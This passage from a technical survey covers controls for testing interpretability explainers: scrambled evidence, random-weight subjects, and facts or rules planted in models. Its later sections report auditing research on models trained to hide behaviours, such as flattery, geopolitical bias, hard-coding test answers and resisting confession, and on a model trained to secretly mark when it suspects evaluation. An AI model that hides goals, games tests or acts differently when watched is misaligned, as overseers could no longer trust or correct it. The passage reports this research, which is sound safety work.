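Here r is the true result, for example a list of attention weights, π(r) is the same list in random order, and α is the scrambled share. The agent sees the true results at α = 0, and the original order is gone at α = 1. The researchers tested seven values of α on the Mary-and-John circuit, with three runs at each. Accuracy hardly changed until α passed 0.7, then fell clearly.

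The flat stretch could mean that Claude filled in from memory as the evidence got worse, or that it could still read the evidence. Some arithmetic makes the second explanation plausible. In one prompt, head 9.9 places 0.87 of its attention on the name of the person receiving the gift. At α = 0.7, that name keeps 0.3 × 0.87, or about 0.26, while 0.61 lands on a random token. The random token stands out more in a single prompt, but the agent starts with results from ten. If the scrambling differs each time, the large value falls on different tokens while the recipient's name keeps getting a similar weight. At α = 0.9, the name keeps only about 0.09, which is easily lost among the other values.

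The fall in accuracy at high noise is more informative, because an agent that only recited what it remembered would have been just as accurate at α = 1. The experiments must therefore have affected its answers. Haklay and colleagues conclude that memory alone can't explain the results, and the curve supports no stronger conclusion. With clean evidence, the agent may still have used its experiments to choose among roles it remembered, and noise would have made that strategy less accurate too.

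Repeating the test on a circuit that Claude can't recite would help separate the two readings. If accuracy also stayed flat up to 0.7 there, the surviving signal would be the better explanation. A sharper test would swap complete sets of results between heads, so that the evidence stayed coherent but belonged to the wrong head. An agent that gave head 9.9 its published role while looking at another head's results would be working from memory.

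### When the published answer is in doubt

All the accuracy figures in this experiment measure agreement with published descriptions, some of which are doubtful. For example, one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, has been labeled a "previous-token head" in published work, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this behavior. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 samples of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head may attend to the previous token more often on the sentences in the original study, but the agent had reason to disagree with the label.

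The box task has the same problem on a larger scale. The published analysis describes 40 heads in LLaMA-7B as fetching the right object, so each should attend to that object most of the time. Haklay and colleagues tested them on 500 examples, and only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half. One did so in 2%. Some heads seemed to promote the wrong object. When the researchers converted one head's output into word probabilities, an incorrect object from the prompt ranked first 66% of the time.

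A wrong reference biases the scores in favour of an explainer that recites the published label and against one that interprets its experiments correctly. Researchers should therefore check the disputed component directly, as Haklay and colleagues did, before counting a disagreement as the explainer's error.

### A subject with random weights

The most expensive of these controls keeps the explainer and replaces the subject with a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied it to the classical pipeline for labelling SAE features. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

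- the normal trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers;
- the model with random weights except for its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with a new random vector for every token each time it appeared, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

The last version was meant to score at chance. For the two re-randomised versions, the researchers matched the mean and variance of each original weight matrix, which kept the scale of the weights realistic.

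They trained SAEs on every version, sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama-3.1-70B write a label for each feature. The same model then scored the labels. It received texts with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

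Heap and colleagues show their scores as curves rather than as a single average. In many settings, the curves for trained and random models lie close together and far from the curve for the version with inconsistent tokens. This similarity held across model sizes and a range of SAE settings. A high average score therefore can't establish that the labels describe anything the subject learned.

It would be wrong to conclude that the explainer made the labels up. A random network still receives real text, and it can pass on much of the structure in that text. Suppose the input vector x is a mixture of many possible features z, only a few of them active at once:

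x = Dz + noise

The matrix D squeezes the features into fewer dimensions. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

This has the same form as before, with WD in place of D, so an SAE can still find the features in z. This derivation leaves out the nonlinear steps in real networks, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks with a nonlinear step. The outputs were still easy to describe with a few active features, in some cases easier than the inputs. Even unstructured random inputs produced outputs that looked fairly sparse, so some of the apparent structure may come from the network's architecture.

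The simplest feature that survives in a random language model is the identity of a token. The word "tasks" enters the network as the same vector every time, so a feature can respond to "tasks" and nothing else. A label that names the token is then accurate and can easily score well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. The spread increased in the later layers of trained models, where more abstract features are likely, but stayed low in random models. Within random models, labels tended to score worse for features with a wider spread. Only trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Comparing scores among features with a similar spread would therefore be more useful than comparing averages.

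Some labels for the random models' features were also plainly the explainer's invention. One feature responded to the letters "Stark", and its strongest examples were "Starkville", the company Stark Raving Solutions and the comic-book hero Tony Stark. Llama labeled it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. If this feature had come from a trained model, a reader might have taken it for a concept of power.

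Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried a related control that keeps the trained subject and randomises part of the SAE. One version fixed the direction of every feature at random, another fixed the weights that determine when each feature activates, and a third trained the directions but kept them close to their random starting values. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs across the standard tests, scoring 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 on the accuracy of automatic labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on using single features to detect concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on using features to edit the subject's behaviour.

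The third version is only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a learned component of up to 0.6 of a direction's length. Even so, these results are more evidence against trusting the scores alone. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for 71% of the variation.

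Random-weight controls are harder to use with verbalizers. A random subject's activations may be unlike anything in the verbalizer's training, so nonsense answers would be weak evidence of how it reads a normal subject. These controls suit methods that researchers can refit from scratch, though refitting can take substantial compute. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one high-end GPU.

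### Errors that can survive all three controls

An explainer that beats the text-only baseline on average can still be wrong in any particular report. The oracle that explained Qwen3's changes of mind beat its baselines, yet about nine in ten of its answers were wrong or too vague to count. An explainer may also lead because the baseline is weak, if the model reading the text is less capable than the explainer or gives longer answers than the scoring allows.

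Scrambling the evidence can show that an explainer responds to it, but not that the explainer reads it correctly. For example, an explainer might find the right topic in the activations but always report approval where the subject represents disapproval. Scrambling would break the link between its reports and the topic, just as it would for accurate reports. Similarly, labels that score higher on a trained subject than on a random one probably depend on something that training changed, but the subject might never use that feature when it produces an answer.

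The controls also don't show whether the knowledge behind a correct answer came from the subject or the explainer. If the explainer is a copy of the subject, it might recover only Alice's name from the activations and supply her country from its own weights. Removing or scrambling the activations would still lower its score. To find out where the knowledge came from, a researcher needs facts that only one of the two models was trained on, such as the biographies of invented people.

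## Planting facts in only one of the two models

Suppose a researcher invents a woman called Elena Marsh who likes fencing, and fine-tunes only the subject on texts that mention this. If an explainer reads the subject's activations on "My name is Elena Marsh" and answers "fencing", the fact probably came from the subject. The researcher can also teach the fact only to the explainer. If the explainer still answers "fencing", it is wrongly attributing its own knowledge to the subject.

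The explainer and the subject may each know or not know a given fact, which gives four combinations. A model counts as knowing the fact if it correctly answers a direct question about it. A faithful explainer, one that reports only what the subject's activations contain, should score as follows.

| | Explainer knows the fact | Explainer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knows the fact | Close to the subject's own accuracy | Close to the subject's own accuracy |
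| Subject does not | Chance | Chance |

A faithful explainer's success depends on whether the model it explains knows the planted fact, while the success of an explainer that answers from its own weights depends on whether it knows the fact itself. Both kinds do well when both models know the fact, so a test under that condition can't tell them apart. Many tests in which the explainer is a copy of the model it explains have this problem, including the one on censored facts in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*.

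The top row also assumes that the activations carry the fact. A model can store a fact in its weights and retrieve it only when the text makes it relevant, so even a faithful explainer may score below the subject. Researchers can plant other things, such as a sentence in an NLA's training text or a rule in the subject's behaviour, but a fact has the advantage of having a single right answer.

### Three sets of invented people

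Li and colleagues had found that a text-only baseline matched their fine-tuned verbalizer on ordinary facts, so they built a dataset called PersonaQA to remove that shortcut. It describes 72 invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts in all.

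The dataset has three versions. In the plausible version, the attributes suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and follows cricket. The shuffled version redistributes the same attributes among the names, so Aziz becomes a skier from France. In the fantasy version, the names and most of the attributes are invented. Gravos Brixuna, for example, comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The invented attributes prevent an explainer from getting answers right by naming popular sports, which it can still do in the shuffled version.

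Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each version. They then ran each copy on the words "My name is" followed by a person's name, so text inversion would recover only a name, and had the explainer complete a phrase such as "The favorite food of". The explainers were again Patchscopes and the verbalizer fine-tuned on LatentQA, and neither had seen the biographies.

To check whether the fantasy subject had learned the planted facts, the researchers gave it openings such as "Thexyx Wyryx is from" and scored its continuations. Its accuracy ranged from 0.50 on board games to 0.92 on music genres, while a Llama not trained on these facts scored 0.00 in every category. The subject had therefore learned most of the facts. But this check used a different prompt from the main test, so it doesn't show that the subject retrieves Wyryx's country when given "My name is Thexyx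 Wyryx".

### Stereotypes in place of facts

The plausible version shows why a text-only baseline isn't enough. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Ministral, the fine-tuned verbalizer named the right country for every person, while plain Ministral scored 0.03 on the same text. Plain Ministral failed mostly because it refused to answer or ran past the 20-token limit, so that comparison alone would have wrongly suggested that the activations held the answer. On the shuffled people, the verbalizer's score for countries fell to 0.01.

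For Llama, the researchers graded the verbalizer's answers about the shuffled subject twice, first against the facts the subject had trained on, then against the plausible attributes it had never seen attached to those names.

| Attribute | Match with the subject's training | Match with the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music genre | 0.06 | 0.49 |
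| Sport | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The verbalizer was inferring a country from the name, since guessing can't explain a match of 0.94 on countries. Its answers were almost always wrong about what the subject had learned.

It is less clear which model's stereotype the verbalizer reported. The subject started as the same Llama model as the verbalizer, and it probably still associated the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan after fine-tuning trained it to associate the name with France. The verbalizer might have read that older association correctly from the activations. The fantasy version avoids this ambiguity because neither model has a stereotype of someone called Thexyx Wyryx.

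### The four cells with fantasy facts

When the fantasy facts were planted only in the subject model, Patchscopes and the fine-tuned verbalizer both scored 0.00 on all six attributes. Ministral gave the same result, apart from a stray match inside a longer word. Vocabulary may be part of the difficulty, since an explainer that wasn't trained on the word "Zephyrball" would have to spell it out from the activations alone. But vocabulary can't be the whole reason, because the shuffled version uses ordinary words and the Llama verbalizer still scored no more than 0.08 on any attribute.

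For the next two cells, Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy set with 200 people but at most ten different answers per attribute. They trained a new subject model on all 200 people. They trained the explainer on 160, fine-tuned it on LatentQA and tested it on the other 40. For the explainer-only cell, they replaced the subject model with a Llama that had not been trained on the fantasy set.

| Who trained on the fantasy facts | Patchscopes | Fine-tuned verbalizer | Faithful explainer |
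|---|---|---|---|
| Subject only (72 people) | 0.00 | 0.00 | Up to 0.50–0.92 |
| Both (200 people) | 0.18–0.47 | 0.15–0.33 | Up to 0.20–0.97 |
| Explainer only (200 people) | 0.24–0.50 | 0.12–0.45 | Chance |

The upper limits in the last column are the subject's own scores, which vary by attribute. The limit of 0.20 is for countries, which the second subject had hardly learned.

Li and colleagues infer that a verbalizer may have to train on the same data as its subject, which would fit an explainer that draws on its own knowledge. But the explainer in the "both" cell had never trained on the 40 people in the test. It had learned which fantasy foods and sports exist, but the researchers had paired them with names arbitrarily, so it could not infer from its training who liked what. The cell is therefore closer to "subject only" with a familiar vocabulary. In the explainer-only cell, the researchers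 describe the names as known to the explainer but don't specify whether they came from the 160 or the 40.

### What guessing would score

The fine-tuned verbalizer gives one answer per question, so if ten answers are equally common, random guessing would score 0.10. The verbalizer averaged 0.24 across the six attributes in the "both" cell. With 40 people, random guessing would score 0.20 or higher on a given attribute only about 4% of the time, and the verbalizer scored that high on five of the six.

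However, an explainer can do better than random without reading anything, by always naming the most common answer. Its score is then the share of people for whom that answer is correct. If 18 of the 40 people liked the same food, it would score 0.45, which is the verbalizer's highest score in either cell. Li and colleagues don't report how often each answer occurs, so the right figure for chance could be well above 0.10.

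Guessing helps Patchscopes much more, because a hit in any of its 32 outputs counts as a correct answer. Suppose those outputs between them name k of the ten possible answers. If the right answer is equally likely to be any of the ten, then

P(hit) = k / 10

A score between 0.18 and 0.50 therefore requires only about two to five different answers among 32 outputs. If all 32 outputs were independent random guesses from the list, the score would be 1 − 0.9³², or 0.97.

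Li and colleagues measured this problem on the shuffled people. They prompted an ordinary Llama 32 times per question, without activations, and counted a question as correct if any of the answers was right. Llama scored 0.19 on both sports and board games, where Patchscopes had scored 0.24 and 0.27. Neither method scored above 0.10 on the other four attributes. They did not repeat this control on the larger fantasy set, where short lists of possible answers make it more important.

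Comparing the two conditions is more robust than relying on either score alone, provided that both tested similar people. Patchscopes averaged 0.35 when the subject model had learned the facts and 0.37 when it had not. The fine-tuned verbalizer averaged 0.24 and 0.27. A faithful explainer would have scored lower when the subject model lacked the facts, but neither method did.

Part of the inference still holds, because the explainers named fantasy foods and sports for a subject that had never encountered them. Those reports are false whether the explainers remembered the answers or guessed. The stronger claim, that a verbalizer succeeds because of shared knowledge, doesn't follow. The rise from 0.00 to 0.24 came with a shorter list of answers and an explainer that now knew the words on it, and both would help a guesser.

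### The probe did no better

To check whether the facts were in the activations at all, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe for each attribute on the 160 people, using the layer 15 activation at the last token of the person's name. On the other 40 people, the probes averaged 0.25, about the same as the fine-tuned verbalizer.

The researchers think this success is more likely to come from the activations than from the probe. But the probe could also have succeeded by learning which answers are common. With only 160 examples for a vector of 4,096 numbers, the researchers used strong regularisation to prevent overfitting, and strong regularisation can push a probe towards the most common answer. A control with random labels, like Hewitt and Liang's, would have shown how much of the 0.25 the probe could achieve without information about the person.

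If most of the text needed none of the planted facts, the subject's activations at that point may not have contained them, and even a faithful explainer would have failed. The subject could still have answered a direct question correctly by looking up the fact only when the question required it. This could also explain the zeros in the subject-only cell.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues has a better measure of chance. They used the shuffled facts and a Patchscopes prompt with a few examples of names and descriptions, and averaged accuracy over the six attributes at each of the first ten layers. Accuracy was between 0.01 and 0.03 when neither model had trained on the facts, 0.02 to 0.03 when only the subject had trained on them, and 0.19 to 0.35 when both had. Guessing can't account for the last result, and the explainer's training made the difference.

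But there are no scores for an explainer with the planted facts paired with a subject without them. If that pair had also scored about 0.3, the explainer would have been responding to the name with facts from its own training. A score of 0.02 would have meant that the facts had to be in both models.

### Facts that activation oracles recovered

In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues reported that activation oracles can recover facts fine-tuned into a subject. The original dataset wasn't public, so they followed its method to make 100 new personas with Claude Sonnet 4, and used only a shuffled version. They fine-tuned several subjects on 500 texts per persona, then gave the oracles the subjects' activations on "My name is" followed by a persona's name. Each oracle had trained on the original model's activations and had never seen the new personas, so the test belongs in the subject-only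 cell.

The oracles answered open-ended questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" For the open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.3 70B), accuracy was about 14%, compared with about 5% for untrained explainers using Patchscopes. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, and adding more kinds of training data made no measurable difference to its accuracy.

Many answers belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so naming one of these every time would score 3–5%. But shuffling doesn't change how common an answer is, so if 20 people liked football, an oracle that always answered "football" would still score 20% on sports. The untrained explainer is a poor measure of this effect because, unlike the oracles, it hasn't learned to give short, plausible answers. A better baseline would be the same oracle reading the original model, which had never learned about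 these people. Karvonen and colleagues do not report this baseline, so the 14% is only suggestive. The 35% would be hard to reach by guessing unless a few answers were very common.

They had no probe either, because most answers occurred too rarely to train one. They cite the earlier probe's 25% as context for their own scores, but that figure comes from different people and may be mostly guesswork. The subjects' knowledge was also fragile. The subjects answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, compared with 50% by chance.

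On the yes-or-no version, the oracles did better than Patchscopes for all four models, and better than the subjects themselves for Qwen and Llama. A later research post, *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, reports that the released Qwen3-8B oracle scored 60% on these questions without any activations. Karvonen and colleagues had measured 69% with activations, so most of the oracle's lead over chance may have nothing to do with the subject. However, the post's author suspects a bug in the original code and warns that the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

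The post also contains some evidence that oracles read the subject's activations. The accuracy of a much smaller oracle, with about 295,000 trainable parameters instead of 175 million, fell to chance without activations. On open questions, its accuracy rose from 6.8% to 11.5% when the activations came from a text that primed the subject. This fits the suspicion that a name alone doesn't always make a subject retrieve the facts it has stored about the person.

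Yes-or-no accuracy can also understate what an oracle detects. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Qwen oracles tended to answer "No" whatever the case. On a test for sycophancy, one had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83, so it usually gave the true cases a higher probability of "Yes" while still answering "No". (The task called PersonaQA in that work asks about the subject's system prompt and involves no planted facts.)

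Karvonen and colleagues' results are compatible with the earlier failures. On Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained only on LatentQA's examples also did poorly with the new personas. Most of the improvement came from adding the classification and text-prediction tasks. The earlier failures may therefore apply more to narrowly trained verbalizers than to verbalizers in general.

### Running all four cells

The PersonaQA experiments changed several things between cells, including the number of people, the list of answers and the models. A researcher can avoid this with one subject, one explainer and four groups of invented people, one for each cell. The subject trains on groups A and B, the explainer trains on B and C, and neither trains on D. Every group is tested with the same two models, so a difference between groups can't come from the models' general skill.

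1. Choose facts that nobody can guess. Ordinary words are better than invented ones, because the explainer can already write them. With 100 people per group and 20 possible answers, each answer should go to five people in every group, paired with names at random. Always giving the same answer then scores exactly 5% in each cell, and stereotypes don't help.

2. Verify the plant in both models after all training is finished. Li and colleagues checked their explainer's knowledge before the LatentQA fine-tuning, which could have erased some of it. Each model should answer well about its own two groups and at chance about the others. The subject also needs a check on the text that will supply the activations. For instance, the researcher can let it continue "My name is Elena Marsh and my favourite sport is", and collect activations just before the answer.

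3. Compute chance from the actual scoring rule. If the test accepts a hit in any of several outputs, the control has to get the same number of attempts. Running the explainer without activations, and with activations from an unrelated name, shows how far its habits move the score from the theoretical 5%. With 100 people, luck alone typically moves such a score by about two percentage points.

4. Run all four cells with the same questions, and subtract the score for group D from those for A and C. Suppose the explainer scores 30% on A, 20% on C and 5% on D. The 25-point gap between A and D is evidence that it reads facts from the subject. The 15-point gap between C and D shows that it also reports facts the subject never learned.

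Group B is more informative if the two models learn conflicting facts about the same people. The subject might learn that Elena Marsh likes fencing and the explainer that she likes rowing. An answer of "fencing" then suggests that the information came from the subject, and "rowing" that it came from the explainer. Li and colleagues propose a similar test, in which the two models give different answers to the same input and the researcher checks whether giving the explainer the subject's activations changes its answer.

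## Planting rules and behaviours for the explainer to find

A planted fact has a short right answer, but an auditor usually wants to know something broader, such as which rule a model applies or what it does when a certain topic comes up. Researchers have therefore planted rules and behaviours and asked explainers to identify them.

### Functions with known definitions

For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote more than 2,000 small functions that imitate parts of a neural network. Some transform numbers or strings. Others respond to a concept, such as road transport, or map a country to its capital. Some have a built-in exception. For example, the capital function might return "undefined" for countries in South America. The explainer, an agent built on a language model, couldn't see the code, so it chose inputs, read the outputs and wrote a description of the function.

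GPT-4, the best explainer, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. One numeric function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. GPT-4 tried every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but reported that the drop happens between −6 and 0. The evidence was correct and complete enough to locate the drop, so this error came from the explainer. Llama-2 often made up outputs without running the function.

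Explainers also tended to start with uninformative inputs, such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to *The New York Times*. When the researchers gave GPT-4 ten words, two of them relevant, its score on concept functions rose from 56% to 89% (chance is about 33%). It scored 89% whether or not it could run further experiments, so its main weakness on these functions was finding relevant inputs.

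### A decision tree inside a model

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, planted rules in a real language model by fine-tuning 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to follow its own randomly drawn decision tree. Each copy reads ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and answers yes or no to a question such as whether to buy the car. Its tree uses only one to four of the fields.

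A third of the subjects learned only to answer. Another third also learned to state the true reason ("yes, because..."), and the rest learned to cite a false rule based on fields that the real rule ignores.

Every explainer received the same ten inputs with the subject's answers, and most also received one extra source of information about those inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the percentage of the subject's answers that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly.

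| Extra information | No explanation | Honest explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The subject's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, with a tree-search program in place of GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

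Gradients measure how much a small change to each field would shift the subject's answer, and relevance patching refines this idea. The logit lens converts activations from intermediate layers into word probabilities. Circuit tracing follows how features influence one another. The 90% confidence intervals for all these methods are about plus or minus two points.

When the subject was honest, its stated reasons were more useful than any tool. This matters for other tests, because an explainer that can use a tool and also question the subject may succeed through the questions alone. Zhong and colleagues put a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the ten answered queries, V the subject's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the subject's answer to it. For the best possible predictor, the gain in accuracy from W satisfies

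0 ≤ gain ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the conditional mutual information, which measures the information W adds about Y beyond that in D, V and X. If W adds none, the gain is zero.

GPT-5.1 isn't the best possible predictor, however. The program in the last row took a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten answers. It had no access to the subject's internals, but it scored two to three and a half points higher than GPT-5.1 with the same answers. The program had the advantage of assuming the rule was a tree, but some of GPT-5.1's mistakes still seem to come from poor inference, so a tool could raise GPT-5.1's score just by making the inference easier.

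How well explainers identified the fields in the rule is better evidence that relevance patching adds information. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, which penalises both missed fields and wrongly named ones. For subjects that gave no explanations, GPT-5.1 scored 78.4 with relevance patching and 61.6 without it, and the program scored 68.0. Knowing the fields wasn't always enough to predict answers. On trees that used four fields, relevance patching raised F1 from 34.0 to 56.7, but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Always giving the more common answer could score up to about 60%. A four-field tree has 15 decision points, and ten examples can't determine them all.

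The researchers also examined the tools' raw scores without an explainer. After they controlled for each field's identity and value, whether the field was in the rule explained a further 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores. It explained only a further 2% for the logit lens, whose scores mostly reflected which field was being scored. GPT-5.1 therefore failed to benefit from the logit lens because the scores contained little information about the rule, not because it misread them.

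### Evidence that the explainer fails to use

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found many cases in *AuditBench* where the explainer did have useful evidence. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. They trained each behaviour into four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 subjects. Two copies learned from example conversations and two from invented documents describing the behaviour. The two copies in each pair also received different training against confessing.

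The explainer was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated a subject and then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat access alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tool used a helper model to write many varied pieces of text for the subject to continue outside the chat format, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. With a simpler tool that required the agent to write the text itself, the agent succeeded only about 35% of the time. The subjects were the same in both conditions, so the agent was failing to use much of its access to them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the simpler tool, the agent never used it.

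Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easier subjects. For subjects trained on documents and less strongly trained not to confess, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool added a vector meant to make the subject more honest, and it cut overall success to 22.3%. Subjects with the vector added often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

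Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent achieves with it. They also measured the tools without the agent, in two ways. A classifier that was given the planted behaviour judged whether each output revealed it or pointed to the right area, and Haiku made ten guesses from the outputs without being given the answer. If the classifier finds no evidence, the explainer isn't at fault for missing the behaviour. If the classifier finds evidence but Haiku can't guess the behaviour, Haiku has failed to form the right hypothesis. If Haiku can guess it from the outputs but fails as an agent, the problem is how it runs the investigation. However, because the classifier is given the answer, it may count clues that no investigator would notice.

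Some of the agent's errors are clear from its transcripts. One subject hard-coded test answers. SAE features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another subject became much more enthusiastic as conversations went on. Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool, described this directly, but the agent mistook the enthusiasm for sycophancy. Agents that read these summaries also questioned the subject about a third as often as agents without them. A researcher who saw only the final guesses might have concluded that the subjects' behaviours were well hidden.

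### Auditing tasks for natural language autoencoders

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs on three things an auditor might want to learn about a subject: what it knows but can't report, why it made a mistake, and whether it invented something. They chose tasks where they could establish the answer without an explainer, and didn't train anything into the subject, Qwen3-8B.

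For the first, Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen infer a blogger's age group from blog posts, the historical period of old books, and an essayist's native language from essays. Qwen did this from the text, and then from an NLA's descriptions of a few activations recorded while Qwen processed that text. It did better with the descriptions under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. Bazzani and Mossing take this as evidence of knowledge that Qwen can't express. But the NLA is itself a retrained copy of Qwen, and it might have used text inversion to draw conclusions that the original model wouldn't. The text did contain usable clues, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

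The second task used multiple-choice questions. Qwen saw 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. The researchers collected cases where it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and cases where it gave the same wrong answer either way. They kept 438 of each, matched for difficulty. A judge then used the NLA's text to decide whether the mark had caused the mistake. Every prompt contained a misleading mark, so an NLA couldn't succeed just by mentioning the mark.

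For the third, the researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because some information was missing. They kept cases where it reliably made up the missing value without disclosing it. A judge looked for signs of invention in the NLA's text, such as "mock license records". It found them in only about 1% of descriptions from transcripts with no invention, so finding them is evidence of invention. Scores varied too much between training seeds to show which NLA was better.

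Bazzani and Mossing followed their NLAs through 500 rounds of training in 12 runs. Every score they tracked rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs got worse at revealing a book's historical period and at naming a plausible method behind Qwen's immediate answers to maths problems. Meanwhile, the rebuilt activations kept getting closer to the originals. The researchers suggest that information useful to an auditor may contribute little to rebuilding an activation, so longer training replaces it with information that contributes more.

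If a well-trained NLA doesn't mention something, a researcher can give the same activations to an earlier version of it. If the earlier version reliably reports the information, the activations probably contain it and the later version has stopped reporting it.

Scores on the misleading-mark task stayed flat after the first 100 rounds. The activations may contain little about what Qwen would have done without the mark. Bazzani and Mossing cite a finding by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues that several activation-based tools predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than the transcript alone.

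### A subject that marks its own suspicion

An explainer's report that the subject suspects a test is especially hard to verify, because asking the subject changes the conversation. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a subject to mark its suspicion without being asked. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training discouraged the subject from mentioning tests or the symbol in its reasoning. Researchers can then use the symbol to label each conversation by whether the subject suspected a test.

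The researchers built their tools on the original Qwen, which had not learned what the symbol meant, and applied them to activations from before the symbol appeared. They scored the tools by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, and took the median over four datasets. The best probe reached 0.661 and the best activation oracle readout 0.632. The Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for how later layers change an activation, reached 0.717. Each figure is the best of at least ten variants, so it probably overstates the method's performance on new data. The oracle's training seems to have added little, because the best readout without it scored 0.580.

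One of the four datasets, a collection of reasoning problems called BBH, had a shortcut. Every prompt started with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. A tool could do well on BBH by detecting the first word.

Whether the low scores elsewhere are the tools' fault depends on what the subject learned to mark.

### Whether the subject learned the intended rule

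When the system prompt identified the subject as one of the invented models, the subject produced the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test. When the prompt also said that this was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. When the prompt said that it was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on all 14 datasets in that comparison. The symbol therefore depends on what the subject is told about being tested.

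On a dataset where models act as agents in a company, however, the rate was only 0.4% even when the prompt announced an evaluation. The planting had failed on that dataset, so a tool that found no suspicion there might have been right. Researchers should therefore measure the planted behaviour on the same kind of input that the explainer will read. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 scenarios per subject and compared the results with those from the original Llama, which also showed how often the behaviour occurred without planting.

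A subject can also learn a rule close to the intended one. Donnelly and colleagues compared where the symbol appeared with the original Qwen's remarks about being tested. The symbol tended to appear on prompts that the original model had said looked like test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42). It was slightly less likely on prompts where the original model had suspected an evaluator's intent (−0.09). The subject seems to have learned something closer to "mark exam questions" than "mark every suspected test". A tool that correctly detected suspicion of a safety test would lose points.

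Researchers can check for this by including inputs on which the two rules disagree, such as a safety test written like an ordinary request and an exam question from a student who needs help. High accuracy on typical inputs isn't enough, because a slightly different rule can also achieve it. Zhong and colleagues kept only subjects that followed their trees on more than 95% of validation inputs, but a rule that disagreed with the tree on 4% would have passed. They limited the effect of such mismatches by scoring explainers on the subject's actual answers rather than on the tree's.

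Training can also plant behaviours that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 transcripts for such behaviours and found that in 20.3% of the transcripts, the subject continued past its own reply and invented the user's next message. They traced this to a bug in the training data, retrained the affected subjects and repeated their experiments. Without this search, an explainer that correctly reported the invented messages would have failed the test.

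### Plants that are too easy to read

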